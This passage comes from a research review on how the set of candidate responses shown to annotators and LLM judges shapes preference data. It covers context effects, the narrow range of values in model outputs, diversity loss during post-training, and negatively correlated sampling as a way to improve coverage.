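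Valkanova and Yordanov note that earlier studies of people found a negligible or reversed decoy effect when the decoy was in an unsuitable position. A reversal is plausible even under the original theory, because a decoy that people don't recognise as inferior takes votes from the option it resembles.

The attraction effect is therefore real under some conditions, but 9 points is not a reasonable estimate of its size for two paragraphs of prose. Chatbot responses don't come with scores for warmth and clarity, and it takes effort to work out that one long answer is better than another in every respect. The effect is most plausible when one response is obviously worse than another, such as when it repeats the other but adds an obvious mistake or breaks off in the middle.

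The dispute is about the attraction effect, so it provides little evidence about how well the compromise effect would hold in realistic choices. Readers may recognise a middle position in prose more easily than dominance. For example, they can usually tell that one reply is firmly religious, another firmly secular and a third somewhere in between.

### Judging responses alone or side by side

Decoy and compromise effects can't occur when annotators see only two responses. But seeing two responses side by side can itself change how people value each one.

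Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students what salary they would offer a programmer who would work in a special language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates, and others saw only one. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average offers:

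| | Experienced candidate | Candidate with high grades |
|---|---|---|
| Seen together | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Seen alone | $26,800 | $32,700 |

When students saw both candidates, the difference between the offers was not statistically significant by itself, but the reversal was highly significant. Hsee explains the reversal by arguing that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Students know what a grade average of 4.9 means, but not whether 10 programs is a lot. Seeing 10 next to 70 helps them judge the number, so they give experience more weight.

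Background knowledge can substitute for a comparison. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues consider two business school applicants with test scores of 610 and 590. Admissions officers who know only that higher is better, and who each see one applicant, should rate them about the same. Both scores look good to officers who know that the average is 500, but if they know it is 600, 610 looks good and 590 looks bad. Expert annotators should therefore be less affected by whether they see responses alone or together, at least on the attributes they know well.

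It isn't always clear whether people judge better when they see options together or separately. In one experiment in Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces, and a few broken ones. The order reversed when people saw both sets. The comparison clearly helped, because anyone could throw the broken pieces away. It is less clear which judgment is better in a dispute between neighbours. When participants compared two settlements side by side, 75 percent found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When participants rated the settlements one at a time, 71 percent rated the equal split as more acceptable.

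Chatbot users usually read a single reply, while annotators usually compare two or more. Annotators may therefore give extra weight to differences that a user would hardly notice, such as eight practical suggestions instead of six. This helps when they are judging accuracy or completeness, because a user benefits from a correct answer even if they never see the incorrect one. For a reply to someone who is grieving, the developer may care more about how it reads on its own, which no amount of pairwise data can measure.

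The two kinds of influence can also combine. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* treats joint and separate evaluation as ends of a continuum, because someone who sees options one after another can remember the earlier ones. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports that adding a third option changed the reversals.

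### What carries over to annotation

Annotators who ranked responses for InstructGPT saw some of the largest sets of responses used in any collection format. Each pair that OpenAI extracted from their rankings had appeared on screen with two to seven other responses, which may have influenced how annotators ordered the two.

The other responses shown can affect ratings too. Huber and colleagues cite older work on perception in which widening the range of things people judged narrowed the differences between their ratings. In PRISM's opening turn, one terrible reply could push the ratings of the other three closer together. This wouldn't matter to a developer who uses only the order of the ratings, but one who treats the gap between two ratings as the strength of a preference would underestimate that strength.

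When annotators see pairs one after another, the context is whatever they remember. Someone who has just read an excellent answer may judge the next responses more harshly. This usually affects both new responses, so it should change a choice between them less than it changes a rating. But a remembered response can still affect the choice if it resembles one of the new ones, and Simonson's unavailable battery shows that an option can influence a choice even when it isn't available.

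Temperature sampling can produce similarity and attraction effects from the same model. If it generates two equally good spiritual replies, they divide the votes of people who prefer a spiritual reply. If one is clearly clumsier, it may instead act as a decoy and help the better one. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a secular reply to a spiritual one, and adding a clumsy spiritual reply shifts preferences by 13 points, as much as the most effective decoys in Huber and colleagues' study. Support for the secular reply would fall to 47 percent. Thirteen points is an upper guess for prose, but near-copies can push the learned reward in either direction, depending on a difference in quality that developers rarely measure. Huber and colleagues similarly note that, in their own field, the similarity effect will look weaker than it is if a set mixes inferior options with equally good ones.

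Developers who deliberately make candidates differ should get fewer accidental decoys but may get more compromise effects. In Community Alignment and OpenAI's study, if the one ordinary model reply in a set tries to please everyone, it may look like the middle option and so win more often than it would in pairs. Developers could test this by comparing its results in sets of four with its results in pairs, while allowing for vote splitting.

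A direct test would fix two responses, A and B, and randomly assign annotators to see them alone, with C, or with D, while randomising positions. If adding C or D raises A's share of choices above its share in the pair, regularity fails and differences in annotators' preferences can't explain the result. Including a response that annotators can read but not choose, as in Simonson's battery experiment, would remove vote splitting. With a single prompt, a study would need about 480 annotators per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 9-point shift from an even split, though it could pool many prompts. The experiments on people described above used products, settlements and job candidates, and the comparable tests on chatbot responses described below used language models as judges, so none of them measures how large the effect is for human annotators.

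A standard reward model can't represent this effect, even if it is large, because it gives a response the same score whatever other responses are shown. Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2018), in *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions*, designed neural networks in which an item's score depends on the rest of the set. In their worked example, item *a* ranks above *b* when the third item is *c*, but below *b* when the third item is *d*. A developer could use such a model to separate the value of a response from the influence of the other responses, but only if the same or very similar responses appear in several different sets. Otherwise, the developer can't tell whether people preferred a response for its quality or because of the responses shown with it.

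### When there is no settled preference to measure

Survey researchers have long known that people sometimes give an opinion only because they were asked for one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this idea to preference data. They cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people's answers to some political questions at different times were only weakly related, as if many had no stable opinion. They also cite later work in which adding a "don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers. The opinions recorded in a survey therefore depend partly on whether people can decline to give one. Annotators who must choose between two chatbot replies can't decline, so their choices are recorded in the same way whether they have no preference or a strong one.

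Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotations into genuine preferences, preferences that the annotator constructs on the spot from whatever stands out, non-attitudes given only because the task requires an answer, and measurement artifacts, such as ratings from someone who misread the response. To look for the last three types, they examined how consistently the same person rated the same or similar material in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

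| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs with ratings at least 15 points apart | 19.9% | 35.7% |
| Median annotator's share of such pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

In PRISM, half the annotators were inconsistent on more than 56 percent of their pairs, but the overall rate was 20 percent, so annotators who rated many similar pairs must have been much more consistent. The median mostly describes annotators who rated few such pairs, and for whom there is therefore little evidence.

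The same person sometimes rates the same or similar content very differently. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave ratings of 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. In PluriHarms, one person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help sabotaging a reactor's safety systems. Among pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 16.7 percent of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

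The researchers classified 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical but the ratings were at least 15 points apart. They labelled 57 percent of them non-attitudes and 32 percent constructed preferences. These percentages apply only to cases that were already inconsistent, not to PRISM ratings as a whole.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased rather than random. But part of the pattern could come from the limits of the rating scale. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so high ratings and consistency would go together even if inconsistent annotators held equally genuine views.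 Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out these annotators would produce a better reward model.

Their study is only indirect evidence about candidate sets, because it compared repeated ratings without deliberately changing the other responses on the screen. But the PRISM participant who rated the same greeting three times may have seen it next to replies from different models each time. If the participant gave it 10 beside three lively greetings and 100 beside three broken ones, the difference would be a context effect, not the absence of an attitude. Researchers could check this by testing whether repeated ratings differ more when the neighbouring replies differ more.

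If annotators have no preference, a developer could add a "no preference" option or give their answers less weight. If they do have preferences but the other responses shown shift them, discarding inconsistent annotators would remove people whose answers vary for a good reason, and the remaining data would still depend on the candidate sets.

### Tests on language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human annotators, so context effects in the models' judgments affect the data they produce. But these effects aren't evidence about people, since a model may make errors that a person wouldn't.

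The closest test to the experiment described above appears in an appendix to Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. Two Llama-3 models ranked three responses at a time from a public dataset called UltraFeedback. The researchers kept responses A and B in the same order and replaced the third response, C, with D. They then counted how often the ranking of A and B reversed:

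| Judge | Third response listed last | Third response listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

The larger model was more stable, but both models reversed their rankings about 6 points more often when the changed response came first, so the results depend on position as well as content. The test doesn't show which kinds of third response cause reversals, so it can't separate attraction from compromise or general instability. To measure instability alone, researchers would need to know how often each judge reverses its ranking when the set stays the same.

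Tripathi and colleagues also found an effect that resembles the difference between joint and separate evaluation. They rewrote the losing response in a pair to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. This reversed the judges' preferences in about 35 percent of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9 percent of cases when the judges scored each response separately. In another test, with responses of equal quality, judges gave identical separate scores 85 to 93 percent of the time but called a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of direct comparisons, even though the instructions allowed ties. For these judges, putting responses side by side exaggerated small differences.

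Valkanova and Yordanov tested for the attraction effect by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters for six occupations. In one example, the first nurse has three years of experience in one skill and six in another, equally important skill, while the second nurse has the reverse. A third candidate, the decoy, has one year less than the first nurse, the target, in each skill. GPT-3.5 chose the target more often when the decoy was present for all six occupations, and GPT-4 did so for five. The order of the candidates strongly affected both models, so the researchers averaged over all six possible orders. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the effect. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect, favouring whichever candidate had the most balanced qualifications.

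A decoy can also make a model less likely to choose the target. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) adapted the original consumer experiment and found that the original GPT-3 chose the target 15 to 17 percentage points less often with a decoy. Flan-T5, a Google model tuned to follow instructions, chose a cheaper target 20 points more often but a more expensive one 18 points less often. Mistral-Instruct chose expensive targets 24 points more often, but its choice of cheaper ones barely changed. These are older models, and newer judges could be more or less stable. Because the direction of the effect varied between models, a developer would have to test the judge that produces the data, using responses like those it will compare.

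## Do language models offer a narrower range of responses than people want?

Omission effects are a serious problem only if there is a wide gap between the responses people want and those models write. Zhang and colleagues looked for such a gap by giving the same everyday prompts to 15,000 people in five countries and to 21 models.

### Two dimensions of values

To compare people and models on the same scale, Zhang and colleagues used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. Inglehart and Welzel used factor analysis, a technique for finding a few dimensions that underlie many answers. The questions covered topics such as the importance of God in people's lives, national pride, and whether abortion is justifiable.

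- **Traditional versus secular-rational values.** Traditional values stress religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride. Secular-rational values put more weight on reason, individual autonomy and social change.
- **Survival versus self-expression values.** Survival values stress economic and physical security, and tend to go with low trust and low tolerance of outsiders. Self-expression values stress environmental protection, equality for women and LGBTQ+ people, and a say in decisions.

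The spiritual and secular replies to the grieving user differ along the first of Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions. Before the main survey, Zhang and colleagues ran an exploratory study with about 200 people per country, who also wrote their own ideal responses to some prompts. The study covered two other dimensions, individualism versus collectivism and views on gender roles, but preferences varied most along Inglehart and Welzel's two.

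### What people chose and what models wrote

The main survey used 60 prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and "What are some productivity hacks?" Each came with four short responses: one from each end of a value dimension, one balanced between them, and a default response from Llama 3.3 70B. About 70 percent of the response sets varied along one of Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person picked their favourite response to each of 20 prompts.

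A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. A person's position on each dimension was their average score. In every country, most people scored near the middle, but a substantial share fell in each of the four quadrants. Countries differed little, perhaps because the prompts weren't political.

The models answered the same prompts freely, 20 times each, at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular-rational or more self-expressive than the balanced response people had seen, and the answers were scored on the same scale. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell in the secular-rational, self-expressive quadrant.

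Zhang and colleagues compared these two sets of scores and found that models matched the preferences of only 41 percent of people. They took the lowest score that any model reached on each dimension, then counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59 percent scored below every model on at least one dimension. The figure describes how far the averages overlap, not how many people disliked what the models wrote.

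Coverage is more directly relevant to preference data. It is the share of candidate sets that contain at least one response expressing a given value. When Zhang and colleagues drew four responses independently from one model, 15 percent of the sets contained a traditional response and 30 percent contained a survival-oriented one, averaged across models. (Elsewhere the paper gives the share of sets without such a response as 60 to 80 percent, which doesn't quite fit these averages.) If traditional responses were equally likely for every prompt, 15 percent coverage would mean that about 4 percent of responses were traditional. A developer would then need about 17 candidates per prompt for an even chance of including a traditional response.

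Language made some difference. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models mostly stayed in the same quadrant but spread out more, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B stressed civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access and saving time in Hindi.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a temperature of 0 and a low setting above it, which the paper gives as 0.5 in one place and 0.1 in another. Coverage didn't rise steadily with temperature, because more randomness in word choice need not produce more variety in values. The models could write the missing responses, though, and did so more often when a prompt asked for several responses with diverse values.

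### How much can the survey support?

Zhang and colleagues created the survey's options by prompting Llama for responses reflecting different perspectives on a dimension, then picking and labelling three of them by hand. They favoured sets of clearly distinct and equally plausible responses, which makes differences in values easier to see than in ordinary chatbot use. Because Llama wrote the options, religious participants were judging Llama's version of a traditional reply, which may differ from what they would have written.

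A more serious problem is that the main analysis excludes every case in which people chose the default response. People chose it 61 percent of the time in the United States, 53 percent in Italy, 51 percent in France, 45 percent in Brazil and 35 percent in India. With four options, random choice would give 25 percent. In most cases, then, Americans preferred the kind of response that a model already writes.

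Zhang and colleagues had a good reason to exclude the default choices. The default usually leaned secular-rational or self-expressive, so including it put two options on one side and only one on the other. Someone choosing at random would then score 0.625 on average instead of 0.5. When they included the default choices as a check, scores shifted towards self-expression, but a significant share of people in every country still fell on the survival side, and scores on the traditional versus secular-rational dimension remained balanced. The gap therefore remains, but it applies to a smaller share of people's choices than the main analysis suggests.

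The exclusion also leaves few choices per person. About 14 of the 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, and removing 61 percent of choices leaves a typical American with fewer than three on each. If people had no preferences and chose at random three times per dimension, about 37 percent of them would still fall on the traditional side. If the lowest model score were exactly 0.5 on both dimensions, about 40 percent of these people would count as matching the models, almost the same as the reported 41 percent.

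The spread of people's scores is weak evidence that their preferences differ, since random error could produce much of it. Each model's score averages over many more prompts than each person's, so it contains less random error, and this alone makes the models look more tightly clustered than the people. But random error can't explain why the models' scores are so far to one side.

GPT-4o's judgments add some error. On the responses that Zhang and colleagues labelled, it was right 80 to 84 percent of the time on the traditional dimension and 88 to 91 percent on the survival dimension. The task also favoured one verdict, because GPT-4o compared each answer with a deliberately balanced one. An answer that never mentions religion or family could count as secular-rational without taking any position. Zhang and colleagues advise against reading much into small differences between models. They argue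 that their training experiments don't need a perfect judge, because they use the same judge to set the goal and measure the result. That argument doesn't apply to the coverage figures, whose accuracy depends on the judge's.

They also acknowledge that two dimensions can't represent all human values. They argue that preference data should at least reveal differences as broad as these, so failing to do so is a bad sign for subtler differences. That is reasonable for other contested values, but the failure is little evidence about tone, length or level of detail, on which models may vary a good deal.

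### Do different models write the same things?

The models in the survey date from early 2025 or before, but other researchers have measured how similar models' responses are without reference to particular values. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured their similarity with embeddings, on a scale where 1 means the same direction in embedding space. The average similarity between a model's own responses exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same Chinese developer produced the same motto word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

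These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers to the same question would be anyway. Jiang and colleagues gave only a rough reference point, a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between responses to unrelated prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same prompt would be more similar than that. Using responses from the original study, they measured pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The share of all same-prompt pairs above 0.8 in the original study was two to three times as high, so the responses do converge, but much less than the comparison with unrelated prompts implied.

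Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly. They asked 15 models, including some from 2026, for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 percent of the 750 responses mentioned a river. The figure was 90.2 percent in responses from 43 of the original study's models. Jiang and colleagues had described two main clusters, rivers and weavers, but only 3.3 percent of those older responses involved weaving, which left one dominant idea and many rare ones.

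That pattern is hardly better for preference data than two clusters would be. Four responses drawn at random would all mention a river 42 percent of the time in the newer pool and 66 percent in the older one. An annotator who dislikes river metaphors often couldn't show it. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might repeat themselves too.

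*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares volunteers' existing answers to 390 prompts in 13 languages with the answers 23 open-weight models gave to the same prompts.

| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque, where small models sometimes produced gibberish that looked like variety. Each prompt had only about three human answers, and these were a quarter as long as the models' answers. Cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the difference between how alike one model's answers were and how alike people's were, but Davey and colleagues didn't report that check for answers from different models.

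Other comparisons also find that models' responses vary less than people's. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites work by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to standard creativity tests resembled one another much more than people's answers did. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared the variety of models' and people's emotional responses in the United States, Mexico and Chile. In all three countries, the models' responses were as varied as if they used about three categories equally often, compared with about five for people.

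Newer models tend to give less varied responses individually, but whether they have become more like each other depends on the measure. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared one model a year from each of five developers between 2024 and 2026, using 25 measures. A model's own responses became more similar on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly within models, while different models moved apart on 14 of the 21 that changed significantly between models. The distance between models fell by 10 percent when measured with embeddings, in line with a study by Patel and colleagues that found convergence since 2023. It rose by 9.6 percent when Qiu and colleagues matched responses sentence by sentence, a method that tracked people's judgments of meaning more closely.

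This gives developers a modest reason to draw candidates from several models instead of one. But the largest difference was in how models end their responses, where the distance rose by 169 percent. A religious annotator choosing between two secular replies with different closing lines still has no religious option. The similarity studies support the survey's finding that model output is narrow, but they don't confirm the direction in which it is skewed, because none of them measures which values are missing.

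### Why are the responses so narrow?

Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share sources of training data, or train on text that other models wrote, but they did not test either explanation. Hamilton and Mimno did trace one model's tendency to write about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its tuning data, according to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026).

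Annotators' taste may be another cause. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports evidence that annotators favour text to which an untuned model assigns high probability, even when the responses are equally correct. This preference is called typicality bias. More data can't remove it, because a reward model that captures annotators' preferences perfectly will capture this one too.

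A slight bias among annotators could have a large effect. Suppose a model writes a conventional reply 80 percent of the time and an equally good unusual one 20 percent of the time, and annotators pick the conventional reply 57 percent of the time. The conventional reply then scores about 0.28 higher. If β, the strength of tuning, is 5, tuning raises the odds of the conventional reply from 4 to 1 to about 16 to 1, so the model writes the unusual reply only 6 percent of the time.

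Preference tuning would narrow the output even without typicality bias, since it magnifies any majority, but sometimes most of the variety is lost at other stages of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the variety of responses after each stage of training for three versions of Olmo 3. Think learned to reason at length from examples written by two other models, Instruct learned from a broader range of sources, and RL-Zero used neither examples nor preference data. The table gives changes as percentages of the untuned model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

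| Version | Training on examples | DPO on preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety before training on any preference pairs, probably because its earlier training examples came from only two models. Instruct lost much more variety to DPO than Think did, partly because it had more left to lose. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites Liu's analysis of other models, which found that training on examples preserved variety and DPO reduced it. The data seem to matter as much as the method, although Karouzos and colleagues compared existing models instead of varying one factor at a time.

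On the prompts from PRISM, many of which concern contested values, the variety of Think's answers fell by 78 percent. That figure is based on how similar the answers were in overall meaning, and in a separate test, Think's answers to these prompts still often contradicted one another. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected different viewpoints or incoherence. Some loss of variety is also desirable, since much of the loss on programming problems came from the removal of wrong answers.

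Tuning can concentrate a model's probability so heavily on one response that raising the temperature hardly adds variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts that call for a random choice among equally good options, and tuned models gave the same option more than 94 percent of the time. On some prompts, the most likely option's lead in log-probability exceeded 14, giving odds of more than a million to one at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 2 halves that lead, but the odds would still be about 1,100 to one.

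However, language models do not always produce narrow output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that, on some datasets, the output of some models varies more than the text they are supposed to imitate.

### When the tuned model writes the next candidates

An uncommon kind of response can disappear quickly when preference data is collected in rounds and each tuned model writes the candidates for the next round. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10 percent of a model's responses are spiritual and the rest are secular, and each round of tuning multiplies the odds of a spiritual response by e⁻¹, or about 0.37.

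| Rounds of tuning | Spiritual responses | Sets of four with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 34% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 15% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 6% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 2% |

A slight preference for the secular reply is enough to produce this decline. With β at 5, the odds fall by this factor when the spiritual reply scores 0.2 lower, which means it loses 55 percent of comparisons with the secular one. After two rounds, 94 percent of candidate sets would lack a response that 45 percent of people prefer. There would also be less evidence about that preference, because the number of random pairs that set a spiritual reply against a secular one would fall from about 1,800 in 10,000 at the start to about 290 after two rounds.

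Developers can slow this loop by restarting each round from the original model, keeping the comparisons from earlier rounds, or taking candidates from other models. Research on a related problem, models trained repeatedly on their own text, suggests that keeping old data helps. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) summarises proofs that variety disappears if each generation's text replaces the earlier data, and results showing that training stays stable if the new text is added to the original human data. But old comparisons can preserve only the preferences they recorded. If the first model almost never wrote a spiritual reply, the first round of data contains little evidence about whether people prefer such replies.

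## Can training recover a preference on which the candidates barely differ?

If no two candidates differ in how spiritual they are, no amount of data will reveal who wants a spiritual reply. If a few pairs do differ, a developer can in principle work out the average preference, but common training methods mostly failed to do so when Zhang and colleagues tested them.

### Why shared features cancel out

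Suppose a person's reward for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a model of this kind, in which the features are the same for everyone but each type of person has their own weights. With two features, how spiritual a reply is and how warm it is, the reward is:

r(y) = w₁ · spiritual(y) + w₂ · warm(y)

In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that the person prefers *a* to *b* depends only on the difference in reward:

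r(a) − r(b) = w₁ · [spiritual(a) − spiritual(b)] + w₂ · [warm(a) − warm(b)]

If the two replies are equally spiritual, the first bracket is zero and w₁ drops out. Take a devout person with weights of 2 and 1, and a secular person with weights of −2 and 1:

| Pair | Devout person | Secular person |
|---|---|---|
| Two secular replies, one warmer | Picks the warmer one 73% of the time | Picks the warmer one 73% of the time |
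| A spiritual and a secular reply, equally warm | Picks the spiritual one 88% of the time | Picks the spiritual one 12% of the time |

Even a million pairs of secular replies would not reveal any difference between these two people. A larger reward model or a better training method wouldn't help, because every value of w₁ fits such data equally well. The score that the trained model gives a spiritual reply would then depend on incidental factors, such as the model's starting weights or how much the reply resembles others in the data.

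Pairs that differ on a feature can still be uninformative if another feature always changes with it. Suppose every spiritual reply is also vaguer than the secular reply beside it, and no other pairs differ in vagueness. The data then show only the combined effect of the two features, so if annotators reject the spiritual replies, a developer can't tell whether they dislike religion or vagueness.

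Real reward models are more complex than weighted sums, and they can apply what they learn from one prompt to another. Comparisons between spiritual and secular wedding toasts might teach a model something about replies to grief. But the contrast has to appear somewhere in the data, even for methods that adapt to individuals. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* studies whether a model can infer a new person's weights from a few of their comparisons. Such a model could not infer w₁ if the replies in each comparison were equally spiritual.

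### From rare responses to rare contrasts

With ordinary sampling, traditional responses are rare but not absent. If every prompt was equally likely to produce one, the 15 percent coverage that Zhang and colleagues measured in sets of four implies that about 4 percent of responses were traditional. Two random samples contrast when exactly one of them is traditional, and the probability of this is then 2 × 0.04 × 0.96, or about 8 percent.

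The assumption of equal chances could make the estimated share of contrasting pairs much too high, but only slightly too low. If 15 percent of prompts always produced traditional responses and the rest never did, coverage would still be 15 percent, but no pair would contrast. With coverage of 15 percent, at most 8.3 percent of random pairs can contrast, however the traditional responses are spread across prompts.

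A developer who collects 10,000 pairs would therefore get about 760 in which the responses differ on this value. That is enough to estimate, to within about 3.5 percentage points, how often people choose the traditional response, so scarcity alone need not prevent the developer from measuring the average preference.

It does make individual preferences hard to find. The median PRISM annotator made 19 comparisons. If 8 percent of those contrasted on traditional values, the typical annotator would have seen one or two such pairs, and about one in five annotators would have seen none. (PRISM drew its responses from many models, so the true rate may differ.)

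### Asking for responses that differ

In negatively correlated sampling, including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely in the same candidate set. Zhang and colleagues did this by having one model write all four candidates together. They used the prompt "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", followed by a note on how to separate the responses. The model has the earlier responses in its context when it writes each new one, so it can avoid repeating them.

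For the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", four independent samples from GPT-4o all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When GPT-4o wrote four replies together, one suggested that the user might need human connection, another offered to talk through the task, a third proposed working on it for just five minutes, and the fourth defended slowing down, saying that life isn't all about productivity.

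On the prompts from the five-country survey, the method raised average coverage of traditional values from 15 to 60 percent and of survival values from 30 to 53 percent, although the instruction named neither. To match these rates with independent sampling, again assuming equal chances across prompts, a developer would need about 23 samples per prompt for traditional values and about 9 for survival values. If each set that covers traditional values has exactly one traditional response, half of its six pairs contrast a traditional response with a non-traditional one. About 30 percent of all pairs would then have this contrast, roughly four times as many as before.

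### The training experiment

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether better coverage leads to better learning. They took the opening prompts of PRISM conversations, used 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and made three datasets that differed only in their candidates:

- independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B at a temperature of 1
- the original PRISM responses, sampled independently from 21 models
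- responses that Llama 3.3 70B wrote together, using negatively correlated sampling

GPT-4o chose the favourites in place of human annotators. In each run it looked for one of four values (secular-rational, traditional, self-expression or survival) and compared the candidates in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. The candidate with the best record became the chosen response, and the other three were rejected.

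The researchers tried four ways of teaching these choices to two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Prompt steering put ten examples of chosen responses in the model's instructions and left the model itself unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model to imitate the chosen responses. DPO started from the SFT model and also used the rejected responses. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, also started from the SFT model. It sampled four new answers to each prompt and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. GPT-4o scored each answer by comparing it with a random candidate from the dataset.

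Finally, GPT-4o compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50 percent means the adapted model expressed the target value no more than the original did. Each cell gives the result for the smaller model and then the larger one, in percent.

| Target value and method | Independent, one model | Independent, 21 models | Negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Secular-rational** | | | |
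| Prompt steering | 50.3 / 50.2 | 50.2 / 50.4 | 53.8 / 56.2 |
| SFT | 51.3 / 49.7 | 49.9 / 50.6 | 57.0 / 55.3 |
| DPO | 52.8 / 51.0 | 52.7 / 51.9 | 70.1 / 64.0 |
| GRPO | 51.9 / 48.6 | 49.9 / 50.0 | 64.4 / 54.6 |
| **Traditional** | | | |
| Prompt steering | 49.0 / 50.5 | 51.1 / 51.6 | 52.5 / 58.5 |
| SFT | 49.5 / 50.2 | 56.3 / 54.1 | 69.6 / 70.8 |
| DPO | 48.9 / 49.8 | 56.3 / 52.9 | 81.2 / 81.6 |
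| GRPO | 51.2 / 61.6 | 58.3 / 58.9 | 82.7 / 79.4 |
| **Self-expression** | | | |
| Prompt steering | 60.9 / 57.7 | 54.5 / 56.2 | 77.0 / 86.2 |
| SFT | 56.8 / 51.2 | 52.3 / 53.6 | 77.1 / 70.3 |
| DPO | 67.6 / 59.0 | 63.2 / 61.5 | 95.8 / 87.1 |
| GRPO | 57.0 / 43.3 | 53.8 / 50.1 | 87.7 / 63.7 |
| **Survival** | | | |
| Prompt steering | 40.1 / 43.3 | 49.4 / 52.3 | 42.8 / 53.0 |
| SFT | 46.9 / 52.2 | 61.4 / 60.0 | 73.9 / 78.4 |
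| DPO | 50.9 / 58.1 | 61.6 / 60.0 | 80.8 / 85.2 |
| GRPO | 49.2 / 57.3 | 65.0 / 62.2 | 79.6 / 88.4 |

Across the three methods that changed the model's weights, win rates averaged 53 percent with independent samples from one model, 56 percent with independent samples from 21 models, and 75 percent with negatively correlated sampling. Zhang and colleagues summarise the change as a jump from close to chance to around 70 to 90 percent. This summary fits most results, but win rates for secular-rational values reached only 55 to 70 percent. Independent sampling was also not always close to chance. Training towards survival values with responses from 21 models reached 60 to 65 percent, so using many models did provide some contrast between candidates.

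Negatively correlated sampling gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations. The exception was using a prompt to steer the smaller model towards survival values, where the 21-model responses did better and both results were below 50 percent.

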